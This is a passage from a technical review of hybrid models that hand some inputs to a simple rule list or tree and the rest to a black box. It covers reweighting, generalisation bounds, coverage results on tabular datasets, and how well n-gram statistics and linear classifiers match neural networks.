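| 60% (4,000 left over) | 40% | 64% | 83% | over 99.9% |
| 95% (500 left over) | 5% | 13% | 28% | 99.9% |

At 95% coverage, $\alpha = 2$ still leaves most of the weight on the 9,500 covered applicants, which keeps the black box from fitting chance patterns in the remaining 500. With $\alpha = 10$, the black box in effect trains on the 500 alone.

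Ferry and colleagues tested values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 10 on COMPAS, Adult and ACS Employment, with minimum coverage between 25% and 95%. When the black box was AdaBoost, an ensemble of many small trees, setting $\alpha = 2$ improved its test accuracy on the leftover inputs in 93% of the experiments. The largest gain was 2.27 percentage points, on ACS Employment at 95% coverage. Gains were modest at low coverage because the leftover examples already made up most of the data. On Adult at very high coverage, heavy weighting led to overfitting and didn't help.

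The 2.27-point gain applies only to the inputs the black box handles. When those make up 5% of all inputs, the hybrid's overall accuracy rises by about 0.1 points. Specialisation therefore matters more to the people whose cases go to the black box than to overall accuracy.

### Why an intermediate coverage might generalise best

Ferry and colleagues also have a theoretical reason to expect that a hybrid can outperform its black box alone on new data. Their argument builds on the grid of 36 cells from the first section, where using a simple model in the middle reduced the number of possible models from $2^{36}$ to $2^{24}$.

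A model with a true error rate above $\varepsilon$ has at most an $e^{-\varepsilon N}$ chance of making no mistakes on $N$ random examples. With $|\mathcal{H}|$ candidate models, the chance that at least one such model makes no mistakes is at most $|\mathcal{H}| e^{-\varepsilon N}$. To keep this bound below 5% for an error rate of 5%, the learner needs 559 examples when there are $2^{36}$ candidates and 393 when there are $2^{24}$. This assumes that one of the candidates is perfect and that the learner already knows which cells belong to the simple model. If it had to pick the region from 4,096 possibilities, there would again be $2^{36}$ candidates and it would need 559 examples.

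Their theorem applies the same reasoning to each part of a hybrid. The hybrid's error rate can exceed $\varepsilon$ only if at least one part's does. If the region is known and has coverage $C$, about $CN$ examples test the simple model and $(1-C)N$ test the complex one. The chance of failure is then at most roughly

$$|\mathcal{H}_c| \, e^{-\varepsilon (1-C) N} + |\mathcal{H}_s| \, e^{-\varepsilon C N}.$$

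The exact version accounts for randomness in how many examples fall on each side. It replaces the first exponential with $\left((1-C)e^{-\varepsilon} + C\right)^N$ and the second with $\left(Ce^{-\varepsilon} + 1 - C\right)^N$, and adds small corrections for the case where every example falls on the same side.

Raising coverage takes examples from the complex model, which makes the first term larger, and gives them to the simple model, which makes the second term smaller. In the rough version, the sum is smallest when the two terms are equal:

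$$C = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\ln\left(|\mathcal{H}_c| / |\mathcal{H}_s|\right)}{2 \varepsilon N}$$

With 1,000 examples, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and a million complex models for every simple one, the best coverage is 36%. Raising that ratio to a trillion lowers the best coverage to 22%, because the complex model needs more of the data. Keeping the ratio at a million but using 10,000 examples raises it to 49%. Ferry and colleagues found the same two tendencies in the exact bound, and call the best coverage a "sweet spot".

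These percentages are unsuitable as settings. The formula's optimal coverage never exceeds 50%, but that limit comes from the proof's requirement that each part's error rate stay below $\varepsilon$, however few inputs that part handles. Ferry and colleagues warn that the bound is loose and that the location of its optimum doesn't indicate what would work in practice. They found the optimum by measuring the area under the bound across all values of $\varepsilon$, in an example with about $3 \times 10^{18}$ simple models. Nearly all of that area comes from values of $\varepsilon$ where the bound on the probability is far above 1 and therefore uninformative. The bound is also above 1 whenever coverage is exactly 0, so it can't show that a hybrid beats a black box used alone.

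Ferry and colleagues recommend trying a range of coverage levels and measuring the results. On COMPAS, hybrids from HybridCORELS-Pre with intermediate coverage consistently beat the black box alone on test data. One of them used three rules about age and prior offences for 42.7% of cases and a random forest for the rest, with an overall accuracy of 68.1%. Ferry and colleagues see this as the effect they predicted in theory, but they also retrained the black box with extra weight on the leftover cases, which could account for some of the gain. They leave identifying the cause to future work.

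### How much the simple model needs to know about the black box

HybridCORELS-Pre chooses its rules without information about where the black box will be accurate. Experiments by Schwartz and colleagues suggest that this often does little harm, at least for decision trees. Their simplest method first grows an ordinary tree with CART, a standard greedy algorithm, without using the black box. It then decides whether each leaf should defer to the black box by comparing the leaf's mistakes with the black box's mistakes plus a penalty $\lambda$ for each deferred example.

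Suppose 200 past applicants reach a leaf, and 150 of them repaid their loans. Approving all 200 makes 50 mistakes, while the black box makes 20. Deferring to the black box adds a penalty of $\lambda$ per applicant. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the total for deferring is $20 + 0.1 \times 200 = 40$, which is less than 50, so the leaf defers. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the total is $20 + 0.2 \times 200 = 60$, so the leaf approves everyone.

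Schwartz and colleagues compared this method with two others that consider deferral while building the tree, one of them by near-exhaustive search. Across 15 real datasets, the three methods' error rates were within 0.6 percentage points of one another on average. The gaps reached 10.9 points on some small datasets, but no method was consistently best.

They also prove that the simple method can't fall much more than 12.5 points behind the best possible tree, provided that CART and the conversion step work well and the black box is about equally accurate everywhere. That guarantee is too weak to explain a gap of 0.6, but the condition on the black box makes sense. If the black box is equally accurate on all inputs, it doesn't matter which ones it receives, and the tree only has to find the inputs that the tree itself predicts accurately. When Schwartz and colleagues built an artificial dataset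 on which the black box's accuracy varied sharply, the trees that took deferral into account did better.

These converted trees still use the black box's predictions to decide which leaves defer, whereas HybridCORELS-Pre has no predictions to use at any point.

### Alternating between trees and black boxes

Heile and colleagues combine the two orders in a model they call a Multistage Defer Tree. It is a sequence of small decision trees, each of which predicts for some inputs and defers the others to the next tree. Whatever the last tree defers goes to a black box. Each tree $T$ aims to minimise

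$$\tau (|T| - 1) + \sum_{i} w_i \left( \mathbb{1}[\text{wrong on } i] + \eta \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{defers } i] \right),$$

where $|T| - 1$ is the number of splits in the tree, $\tau$ the penalty for each split, $\eta$ the penalty for each deferral and $w_i$ the weight of example $i$. If the tree defers an example, "wrong" refers to the black box's prediction. The objective for the whole sequence has the same form. It adds up the splits of all the trees and charges $\eta$ only for inputs that reach the final black box.

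One tree isn't enough because an optimal tree already contains every split that lowers the objective. Suppose a leaf defers 1,000 examples, with $\eta = 0.05$ and $\tau = 5$. Deferring them adds 50 to the objective, on top of the black box's errors. Any subtree that matched the black box there with fewer than ten splits would add less than 50, so the optimal tree would already contain it. The same calculation would apply to a second tree with the same data, weights and penalties.

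The training loop therefore changes the conditions at each stage:

1. Train a temporary black box on the weighted data, with all weights equal to 1 at the start. Heile and colleagues mostly use XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of hundreds of trees.
2. Fit a tree that can predict or defer to this black box.
3. Find the examples that this tree and all earlier trees defer. Stop if there are none, or if the tree hasn't reduced their number.
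4. Give more weight to the deferred examples and those near them, and return to step 1. The experiments allowed at most six trees.
5. Train the final black box with the last set of weights.

In step 2, the algorithm tries every possible split, completes each side with a quick greedy tree and keeps the split with the lowest total objective value. It then repeats this on each side. An optional setting multiplies $\tau$ by the average weight. If the average falls to 0.4, $\tau$ falls from 5 to 2, and a subtree of up to 24 splits could be worth using for the 1,000 examples.

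The first tree learns to defer inputs to a black box, but the final model has no black box and sends those inputs to the second tree. Heile and colleagues tried to fix this mismatch by refitting each tree against the models that actually follow it. Refitting clearly improved results on some datasets, such as one of tic-tac-toe positions, but worsened them on several others, so they don't use it by default.

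The result remains fairly readable. Each leaf that makes a prediction becomes one rule, with no more conditions than the tree's depth. A model for detecting phishing websites has three trees, which reduce to five, two and two rules, and a black box that classifies the websites on which all three trees defer. For a website that the third tree classifies, the full explanation also includes the conditions that led the first two trees to defer.

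Deferral can be very sensitive to $\eta$. On a dataset for predicting which customers will leave a company, increasing $\eta$ fivefold with the split penalty held constant reduced the share of inputs the model deferred from 100% to 14%. Accuracy went from 95.7% to 95.5%.

### Deferring to a black box that has memorised its data

A hybrid compares its two models on training data, where the black box may appear more accurate than it is. Heile and colleagues point out that this can send inputs to the black box exactly where it has overfitted. If the black box has memorised the training labels in some part of the input space, no small tree can match its apparent accuracy there, so the tree passes those inputs to the black box.

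Suppose 70% of a group of applicants repay, and nothing in the data distinguishes them from the 30% who don't. A rule that approves everyone is wrong about 30% of them, both in training and afterwards. A black box that has memorised each past applicant's outcome makes no mistakes in training. But if it gives each new applicant the outcome of the most similar past one, it will be wrong about 42% of them, because two random members of this group have different outcomes 42% of the time. With a penalty of 0.05 for deferring to the black box, the training loss per applicant is 0.05 for deferring and 0.30 for using the rule. Training therefore assigns the group to the black box, which is unreadable and less accurate than the rule on new applicants.

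As evidence, Heile and colleagues report test error for hybrids with a single tree, separating the inputs that the tree handled from those it deferred. Six of their nine datasets appear here:

| Task | Error where the tree predicts | Error where it defers |
|---|---|---|
| Detect phishing websites | 0.7% | 11.8% |
| Predict high demand for rental bikes | 1.6% | 14.9% |
| Predict which customers will leave | 3.0% | 14.2% |
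| Identify highly rated wines | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Assess risk on home-equity loans | 25.6% | 36.4% |
| Predict reoffending (COMPAS) | 31.6% | 36.2% |

The other three datasets show the same pattern. But a hybrid that works perfectly would also make more errors on deferred inputs, because it sends the easy ones to the tree. To show overfitting, one would have to compare the black box's training and test errors in the deferred region, or test whether a simple model would have done better there.

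In another, more informative experiment, they replaced the black box's prediction for each of its training examples with predictions from black boxes that weren't trained on that example. This keeps memorised labels from influencing the comparison, so it should have improved the choice of what to defer. Instead, accuracy fell on five of six datasets, by up to one percentage point, and stayed the same on the sixth. Either memorisation did little harm on these datasets, or the reweighting in step 4 had already corrected for it.

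### How reweighting helps

Heile and colleagues could have trained each later stage only on the deferred examples. They show that the gains from successive trees would then simply add up on the training data, but with fewer examples at every stage, both the trees and the black boxes would be more likely to overfit. Their method keeps all the examples and gives them weights:

$$w_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the trees so far defer } i \\ (1 - \mu)(1 + d_i)^{-\gamma} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

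Here $d_i$ is the smallest change to the example's features that would make the trees defer it. For numerical features, the method measures this change in percentiles, which puts age and income on the same scale. Suppose the trees defer applicants who are under 25 and have debts above half their income. An older applicant with debts that high has a distance of 0.2 if a fifth of the data lies between their age and 25. With $\mu = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 2$, this applicant's weight is $0.8 \times 1.2^{-2} = 0.56$, and one at a distance of 1 has a weight of 0.20.

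When $\gamma = 0$, distance has no effect and the scheme is equivalent to Ferry and colleagues' weighting, with $\mu = 0.63$ corresponding to their $\alpha = 1$. The scheme adds to theirs by giving similar cases more weight than distant ones. The similar cases supply extra evidence about the deferred region, which makes it harder for the next black box to fit chance patterns in a small sample.

However, this doesn't remove the original cause. The first black box trains with equal weights, and the first tree still uses that black box's predictions on its own training data. A later tree can take back part of an overfitted region, but only if the retrained black box no longer appears too accurate to beat there.

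### Compressing the final black box

Retraining the black box on what remains didn't make it measurably more accurate in Heile and colleagues' experiments. On the deferred inputs of ten datasets, the retrained XGBoost model's accuracy differed from the original's by between −1.7 and +0.4 points, and none of the differences was statistically distinguishable from zero. Some estimates are imprecise, and on one dataset the interval runs from −7.3 to +4.0 points. Ferry and colleagues' gains of up to 2.27 points came from AdaBoost with default settings, whereas Heile and colleagues tuned XGBoost for up to 12 hours per data split. A well-tuned model may already fit both regions well enough that specialising it doesn't improve accuracy.

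Specialisation allows the black box to be smaller. The trees' defer leaves define exactly which inputs can reach it, so any split inside it that sends all those inputs the same way can be removed without changing any predictions. For example, if the trees defer only applicants under 25, the black box doesn't need to check whether an applicant is under 40.

Heile and colleagues counted how many splits XGBoost evaluates for each deferred input. On the phishing data, retraining and compression together reduced the number from 4,071 to 2,550. Across 18 datasets the median reduction was only about 6%, and the number rose slightly on one. Making a separate compressed copy for each part of the deferred region raised the median reduction to about 26%. Even the smallest of these models, the one for COMPAS, evaluates about 800 splits per person, far too many for anyone to follow.

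## How much of a tabular dataset simple models can take over

Four research groups have measured how much of a dataset a simple model can handle before accuracy falls too far, and their estimates range from 10% to almost 100%. They used different datasets, allowed different losses of accuracy and summarised their results in different ways.

| Study | Datasets | Loss of accuracy allowed | Coverage |
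|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | 5 | none | 10% to 91% |
| Ferry and colleagues | 3 | none | about 70% on two of them |
| Frost and colleagues | 13 | 0.5 points on validation data | 12% to 99.9%, with a mean of 68.6% |
| Heile and colleagues | 25 | 2 points | about 60% or more on every dataset |

### Coverage with no loss of accuracy

For each black box, Wang trained hybrids with a range of penalties and rewards and reported the highest free coverage. The black boxes for the tabular datasets were three tree ensembles (random forest, AdaBoost and XGBoost). The black box for Yelp restaurant reviews was an LSTM, a neural network that processes text word by word.

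| Task | Records | Black box's accuracy | Free coverage | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency among young people exposed to violence | 4,023 | 90–91% | 61–82% | 1–2 |
| Credit card default | 30,000 | 82% | 89–91% | 3–4 |
| Reoffending after prison | 11,645 | 69–74% | 65–82% | 1–2 |
| Readmission of diabetes patients | 100,000 | 64% | 10–26% | 4–5 |
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews | 1,000 | 76% | 43% | 2 |

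The Yelp model is less simple than its rule count suggests. It is counted as two rules, a list of positive words and a list of negative words, but the lists contain 19 words in total, and each word is a rule under Wang's own definition.

On the juvenile data, accuracy stayed almost flat up to about 70% coverage and then fell quickly. The remaining 30% also took many more rules to describe.

Free coverage didn't always fall when the black box was more accurate. On the reoffending data, it was 79% with AdaBoost (69% accurate), 65% with XGBoost (74%) and 82% with a random forest (73%). Some of this variation probably comes from Wang's random search, which can return quite different rules from one run to the next.

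The figures are also likely to be somewhat too high. Wang appears to have chosen the winning hybrids by their results on the test set, since the paper describes no separate data for that choice. The juvenile test set has about 805 people. Suppose that only one of the two models, the hybrid or the black box, is right for 5% of them. Chance then typically moves the measured difference in accuracy by about 0.8 points. A hybrid that is really 0.8 points less accurate than the black box would look at least as good about one time in six, and picking the highest coverage from a set of hybrids favours these lucky results. The same calculation gives 0.3 points for the credit data, with 6,000 test cases, and 1.6 points for Yelp, with 200.

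Ferry and colleagues avoided this problem by training on 60% of each dataset, choosing the best hybrids on another 20% and measuring those hybrids on the last 20%. On Adult and ACS Employment, the census datasets for predicting income and employment, hybrids still reached about 70% coverage while matching the accuracy of the black box alone. This held for all three kinds of black box they tried, so it is better evidence than Wang's figures that a simple model can take over large regions without reducing accuracy.

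One of their hybrids for ACS Employment uses four rules to cover 73% of people:

1. Older women are not employed.
2. Husbands and wives of the householder who have no disability are employed.
3. Older people born in the country are not employed.
4. Householders who have no disability are employed.

AdaBoost handles everyone else, and the hybrid is 73.7% accurate overall.

### Coverage with a small loss

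Frost and colleagues tested 13 datasets with their tolerance of half a percentage point. For each dataset, they picked the best of four kinds of black box, then averaged the test results over ten random splits. Half of the datasets had coverage above about 80%. The median loss of accuracy on test data was 0.2 points. Frost and colleagues also report a mean loss of 0.2, but the mean calculated from their published results is 0.3. The largest loss was about one point, on spam detection, where the rules covered 91% of emails.

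Coverage varied far more than accuracy. On the heart disease dataset, which has only 270 patients, a single rule covered 12% of cases, while on COMPAS, 15 rules covered 99.9%. The first few rules often provided most of the coverage. In one mammogram example, three rules covered 63% of cases and lowered accuracy by less than one point. The first classifies a mass as benign if it is round with a sharply defined edge. Across the ten splits, 15 rules covered 95% of cases.

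Heile and colleagues set a looser limit of two points below XGBoost, and their hybrids met it on all 25 datasets when the black box handled about 40% of inputs. But a single decision tree with no black box was already within two points on 17 of the datasets, so the other eight show what a hybrid adds. The hybrids in this table could defer at most 25% of inputs to the black box.

| Dataset | Single tree | Hybrid | XGBoost | Share the hybrid deferred |
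|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 88.9% | 91.0% | 91.0% | 21% |
| Phishing websites | 95.3% | 97.3% | 97.3% | 19% |
| Spam | 92.5% | 95.0% | 95.3% | 19% |
| Highly rated wines | 83.4% | 87.9% | 88.6% | 20% |
| Gamma rays in telescope images | 85.4% | 87.6% | 88.5% | 23% |
| Tic-tac-toe positions | 93.8% | 98.9% | 100% | 3% |
| Madeline (competition data) | 84.1% | 86.3% | 87.0% | 11% |
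| Rl (competition data) | 76.1% | 79.7% | 82.8% | 14% |

Only the Rl dataset is still more than two points short, so it alone accounts for the 40% figure. On the other 24 datasets, covering at least three-quarters of the inputs was enough.

Heile and colleagues used the test inputs to check how often each hybrid deferred, but chose among hybrids by their accuracy on validation data. Deferral rates were nearly the same in training and testing, so using the test inputs probably made little difference.

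A fixed tolerance of two percentage points is generous where the black box is very accurate. XGBoost misclassifies 2.7% of phishing websites, so a model two points less accurate would make about 75% more mistakes. On COMPAS, where XGBoost misclassifies 32%, such a model would make about 6% more.

### Why older hybrids did poorly in the newest comparison

Heile and colleagues found that no older hybrid method could come within two points of XGBoost on all 25 datasets without deferring most inputs. Much of the difference between this finding and the high coverage in the earlier papers comes from how each group summarised its results. Whether a method meets a standard on all 25 datasets depends on its worst one, which an average would hide. For example, the black box handled 88% of cases on heart disease, Frost and colleagues' worst dataset, and at least 74% of the diabetes patients in Wang's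 study.

The results also depend on the choice of datasets. Heile and colleagues' closest comparison of the methods used four datasets on which XGBoost beat a single tree by more than two points, and simple rules do worst on such datasets. The difference in tolerance can't explain the poor results, because a two-point tolerance is more lenient than the limits in the earlier studies.

Some of the earlier black boxes were also easier to match. On Adult, Frost and colleagues' black box was 84.0% accurate, while Heile and colleagues' XGBoost reached 87.0% and even their single tree reached 86.0%. The two groups used different versions of the data, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but rules that cover 90% of Adult with little loss of accuracy compared with the first model might lose more compared with the second.

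Finally, the older methods ran under conditions that may have held them back:

- Heile and colleagues gave HybridCORELS ten minutes for each setting, compared with an hour in Ferry and colleagues' experiments. Its software also forced them to train its XGBoost model on the candidate rules instead of the original features.
- They wrote their own version of Frost and colleagues' method, with settings that made the rules cover at least half of the training data. The original could stop after one rule, as it did on heart disease.

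The new method may well be better, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

### Comparing black boxes with a constant guess

Sometimes a simple model matches a black box because the black box has learned very little. To check for this, we can compare both with a baseline that always guesses the most common class. The next table does this for six of Heile and colleagues' datasets, using the class counts in the public data. The last column shows a single tree's gain over the baseline as a share of XGBoost's gain.

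| Task | Always guessing the commonest class | Single tree | XGBoost | Advantage kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is an abalone male? | 63.4% | 63.1% | 63.2% | no advantage |
| Will a student pass? | 84.6% | 82.9% | 80.5% | no advantage |
| Will a customer accept the bank's offer? | 88.3% | 90.5% | 90.9% | 85% |
| Will a client default on a credit card payment? | 77.9% | 82.0% | 82.0% | 99% |
| Does a person earn over $50,000? (Adult) | 76.1% | 86.0% | 87.0% | 91% |
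| Is a wine highly rated? | 80.3% | 83.4% | 88.6% | 37% |

The first two datasets shouldn't count as successes for simple models, because XGBoost does no better than a constant guess there. On the wine data, the tree trails XGBoost by only five points, but that gap is almost two-thirds of XGBoost's advantage over a constant guess. A hybrid that defers 20% of the wines to XGBoost keeps about 91% of that advantage.

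Bank marketing is a weak test for a different reason. In Frost and colleagues' version of the data, 88.7% of customers decline and the black box is 89.9% accurate. Their rules covered 99.1% of customers and lost 0.1 points of accuracy. But a model that predicted "no" for every customer would lose only 1.2 points, so it could replace the black box completely if a two-point loss were allowed.

Credit default is a better case, since the tree keeps nearly all of a real four-point advantage. Even so, Wang's free coverage of about 90% is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose a black box predicts default for a share $p$ of clients and is right about a fraction $\pi$ of them. Compared with predicting "no default" for everyone, it corrects $p\pi$ errors and introduces $p(1-\pi)$ new ones, so its accuracy is higher by

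$$p\pi - p(1-\pi) = p(2\pi - 1).$$

If the advantage is 4.1 points and two-thirds of the predicted defaults are correct, then $p$ is about 12%. The black box would predict "no default" for the other 88% of clients. Rules that picked out those clients would reach 88% coverage without distinguishing between any of them. Similarly, the only rule in one of Wang's hybrids for the juvenile data predicts no delinquency for 78% of the respondents.

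### Labels without a ranking of risk

All four studies measure success by accuracy, which only measures whether a prediction falls on the right side of a threshold. But a lender usually wants to know how risky each client is, to set interest rates or decide whose file to review first.

Suppose a rule labels 1,000 clients "no default", and 120 of them default. The black box separates the same clients into 500 with a 4% risk and 500 with a 20% risk. Both risks are below one half, so it also labels everyone "no default", and both models are 88% accurate. Replacing the black box with the rule doesn't lower accuracy, but the lender can no longer tell that one group is five times as risky as the other. The black box's AUC on these clients is 0.69, while the rule's is 0.50, no better than chance.

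Each rule could also include the default rate of past clients who matched it. This would rank clients who match different rules, but not clients who match the same one. Since one rule covers 78% of clients, most of the ranking would still be missing. Additive models and other scoring models avoid this problem because they give almost every client a different score. Whether a simple model can take over a region without loss therefore depends on whether the user needs a decision or a risk estimate.

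### What the rules can express

Rules can have low coverage even on a problem that a simple model can solve. On Mushroom, a dataset for predicting which mushrooms are poisonous, Frost and colleagues' rules covered only 26.5% of cases. But their "black box" was itself a decision tree, because a tree had performed best among the candidate models. In a separate test, a tree with 15 rules classified every mushroom correctly without a black box. Coverage was low because the rule search allowed only one condition per rule and required each rule to cover at least 20% of the data.

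On four other datasets, the best black box was a support vector machine. The candidates included linear support vector machines, which are weighted sums of features and may be readable if there are few features.

Tic-tac-toe has a similar problem. The task is to decide from a finished board whether the first player has won. XGBoost gets every board right, while a single tree gets 93.8%. A list of eight rules, one for each line of three squares, would also get every board right. But each rule needs three conditions, so a search limited to two conditions per rule can't find any of them. A tree has difficulty because the lines overlap, and it has to repeat the same checks on many branches.

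In Monk2, another of Heile and colleagues' datasets, the label depends on whether exactly two of six attributes have their first value. That rule is easy to understand, but a tree that checks one attribute at a time needs 41 leaves to express it. Their single tree was 100% accurate, so it counts as a full replacement, although a reader might not work out the rule from so many leaves.

More flexible readable models can extend coverage. Heile and colleagues tried replacing the final XGBoost model with an additive model that also includes some interactions between pairs of features, which made the whole system readable to some degree. The replacement was almost as accurate on some datasets but clearly worse on bike rentals and phishing. Coverage figures apply to a particular kind of simple model, and a low figure may only mean that the researchers tried the wrong kind.

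### Why simple models often suffice

The finding that very simple models do well is older than hybrid models. Holte (1993), in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, tested rules that use only one feature. On most datasets, the best such rule was as accurate as the rules from most machine-learning systems of the time. According to a later review, the study used 16 datasets, and on most of them Holte's program was only a few points less accurate than the decision-tree program C4.

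Holte's comparison came before random forests and XGBoost, so it doesn't show that one-feature rules can match today's black boxes. The title also limits the claim to commonly used datasets, which may be easier than the problems people face in practice. The datasets in the recent studies may be easier too. Adult and COMPAS each appear in three of the four studies, so the results are not fully independent.

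Rudin's explanation for such results is noise in the labels. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe how noise leads analysts to simpler models in four steps, which *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) also sets out:

1. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from one sample to the next.
2. Models that fit the training data closely then do worse on new data.
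3. Analysts notice this when they test on held-out data, and switch to a simpler class of models.
4. In the simpler class, a larger fraction of the models perform close to the best one. Moving to a more complex class adds bad models exponentially faster than good ones.

A small calculation shows why noise makes models harder to tell apart. If a model's error rate is $e$ and a share $\rho$ of the labels flip at random, its measured error becomes

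$$e' = \rho + (1 - 2\rho)\,e.$$

If a complex model has 2% error and a simple one has 6%, flipping 20% of the labels raises their errors to 21.2% and 23.6%, so the gap shrinks from 4 points to 2.4. With 500 test examples, the typical sampling error in the complex model's measured error rate also grows from 0.6 points to 1.8, which makes the smaller gap harder to measure.

Besides noise, Rudin requires that simple models be able to approximate complex ones. Suppose every complex model has a simple model within a small distance of it. If the Rashomon set of nearly optimal models contains a whole neighbourhood of that size, it must contain a simple model. If it contains four separate neighbourhoods of that size, it must contain at least four simple models.

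Several measurements fit this account. Heile and colleagues found almost no gap between a single tree and XGBoost on COMPAS (67.3% and 67.6%) or home-equity loans (70.5% and 71.2%), where outcomes are hard to predict. The gaps were wider on phishing and spam, where nearly perfect prediction is possible. Their paper cites both Semenova and colleagues and a 2024 follow-up by Boner and colleagues.

Other results fit the noise argument badly. Diabetes readmission looks like a very noisy problem, since no black box exceeded 64% accuracy, yet it had the lowest free coverage in Wang's study. The argument may hold there for some simple model but not for one with five rules. The test set of about 20,000 patients also made small losses of accuracy easier to detect. Wine ratings depend on people's taste, yet a tree still trailed XGBoost by five points. A simple model can also do well without noise,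 since Mushroom's labels are perfectly predictable and a small tree predicts them. The amount of noise is a useful hint about whether a simple model will do, but it can't replace training one and measuring the result.

### Stronger black boxes

All of these coverage figures depend on which black box the simple model has to match. If a new black box made fewer errors everywhere, the rules could match its accuracy only in regions where they already at least matched the old one. The share of the data they could cover without losing accuracy would therefore fall or stay the same.

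TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on a very large number of artificial tables, may provide a stronger black box. It takes a new table's training examples as input and makes predictions without further training. Heile and colleagues tested it on five datasets, alone and as the black box in a hybrid that could defer at most 25% of inputs.

| Task | Single tree | XGBoost | TabPFN | Hybrid with TabPFN |
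|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers leaving a company | 94.2% | 95.7% | 97.2% | 96.8% |
| Phishing websites | 95.3% | 97.3% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Home-equity loans | 70.5% | 71.2% | 71.4% | 70.8% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 67.3% | 67.6% | 67.9% | 67.2% |
| Students passing a course | 82.9% | 80.5% | 81.5% | 81.2% |

TabPFN made a clear difference only on the customer-churn data, where the single tree's shortfall doubled from 1.5 points to 3.0, so it would no longer pass a two-point test. The hybrid stayed within half a point while still using trees for at least three-quarters of customers. On COMPAS and home-equity loans, TabPFN gained at most 0.3 points over XGBoost, as one would expect if noise already limits every model.

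The results are less favourable if no loss of accuracy is allowed, because the hybrid was 0.3 to 0.7 points less accurate than TabPFN on four of the five datasets. Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between data splits. The five datasets are also small, with 649 to 11,055 rows. Later versions of TabPFN and its competitors could further shrink the region simple models can take over, most likely on tasks such as predicting which customers will leave, where XGBoost had missed part of a predictable pattern.

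## How much of a neural network's work on images and text simpler models can do

Nearly all the hybrids so far worked on tables, where each column already means something to a person. Images and text consist of pixel values and strings of words, and a short rule about a single pixel captures very little of the image. Only Wang's lists of positive and negative words, which replaced a neural network on 43% of restaurant reviews, started from raw text.

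Either a readable model or a smaller neural network could substitute for a neural network on images and text. A readable model would let people follow its decisions. A smaller network takes less computation to run, but combining it with a larger one leaves the system as opaque as before, because people can't read either network. The finding from tabular data applies much better to smaller networks than to readable models. In some tests, smaller networks did as well as a large model on most inputs, whereas the best measurements of readable models show only how often they match a network's output.

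### Word counts in place of a transformer

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. An older kind, the n-gram model, predicts from counts. If "once upon a" appears 100 times in the training text and "time" follows it 98 times, the model gives "time" a probability of 98%. The whole table of counts is too long for anyone to read, but each prediction can be explained by a few counts that anyone can check.

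*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) measured how often such counts give the same prediction as a transformer. One transformer, with 160 million parameters (adjustable weights), was trained on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-4. Another, with 1.4 billion parameters, was trained on Wikipedia. Each of Nguyen's rules uses up to the last seven tokens. It keeps each token, drops it, or replaces it with a wildcard, then counts what followed the resulting pattern in the training data. For "the tired dog", one rule uses all three words, another uses "the dog", and a third uses "the * dog", which also matches "the brown dog".

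This gives several hundred rules. For each token of a held-out text, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's, then checked whether the rule and the transformer ranked the same token first.

| | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Best rule for each token agrees with the transformer | 78–79% | 65–68% |
| One fixed rule agrees with the transformer | 56.7% | 43.9% |
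| Transformer predicts the actual next token | 69.6% | 54.9% |

The ranges in the first row come from two ways of measuring closeness. The fixed rule uses the longest run of recent tokens, up to seven, that also occurs in the training data.

The first row does not measure coverage, because choosing the best rule requires the transformer's prediction. Only the fixed rule could run without the transformer. With a large enough set of rules, the best rule would also match any model's predictions every time. Nguyen gives the example of a set in which each word in the vocabulary has a rule that always predicts it.

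To check for this, Nguyen also compared the full probabilities using the variational distance, which is the share of probability that would have to move between tokens to turn one prediction into the other. With one token of context, the average distance between the best rule and the transformer was 0.74 on TinyStories and 0.77 on Wikipedia. With seven, it fell to 0.27 and 0.39. Rules that use more context do come closer to the transformer, but on Wikipedia almost two-fifths of the probability would still have to move on average.

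These figures measure fidelity, and a rule can be faithful to the transformer without being correct. In one held-out story, the next word after "Roxy loved to" was "climb". The transformer and the closest rule both predicted "play", which counts as agreement though both were wrong. Later, the next token was "climb" again, as the start of "climbed". The rule predicted it but the transformer predicted "would", so the rule's correct prediction counts as a disagreement. Agreement of 78% implies only that the rules' accuracy is within 22 percentage points of the transformer's.

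Nguyen calls the result a description of the transformer rather than an explanation, because we can't tell in advance which rule will fit. Nguyen also trained five transformers on the same stories in different orders. Where their predictions were similar, some n-gram rule tended to match them closely, even for sequences that were rare in the training data. Agreement between training runs might therefore identify the tokens where an n-gram rule can replace the transformer, although measuring it required training five transformers.

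Agreement with the best rule hardly changed with model size. On Wikipedia, it was 63.8% for a model with 160 million parameters and 65.0% for one with 1.4 billion, while the models' own accuracy rose from 50.0% to 54.9%. But even the larger model is tiny by current standards, and Nguyen doubts that rules about literal word sequences can describe how a state-of-the-art model writes a rhyming poem about mathematics.

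Later work has used n-gram counts in other ways. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) cites evidence that, during training, a model's probabilities first follow the frequencies of single words and then those of longer and longer sequences. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) looks for the parts of transformers that predict from the latest token alone. *The COUNT* (2026) gives a language model extra input from a table of n-gram counts, without replacing any of the network.

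### Networks learn the linear part first

The order in which networks learn may help explain why simple models can match them on some inputs. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained networks on four yes-or-no tasks, such as telling animals from objects in small photographs. They compared each network with a linear classifier, which decides by a weighted sum of the input values.

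Equal accuracy wouldn't show that the two had learned the same thing, since they could be right about different images. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore measured how much of the network's success the linear classifier explains:

$$\mu = I(F;Y) - I(F;Y \mid L)$$

Here $I(F;Y)$ is the information that the network's output $F$ gives about the label $Y$. The second term is the information that $F$ adds about $Y$ once the linear classifier's output $L$ is known. If this term is zero, the linear classifier explains all of the network's success.

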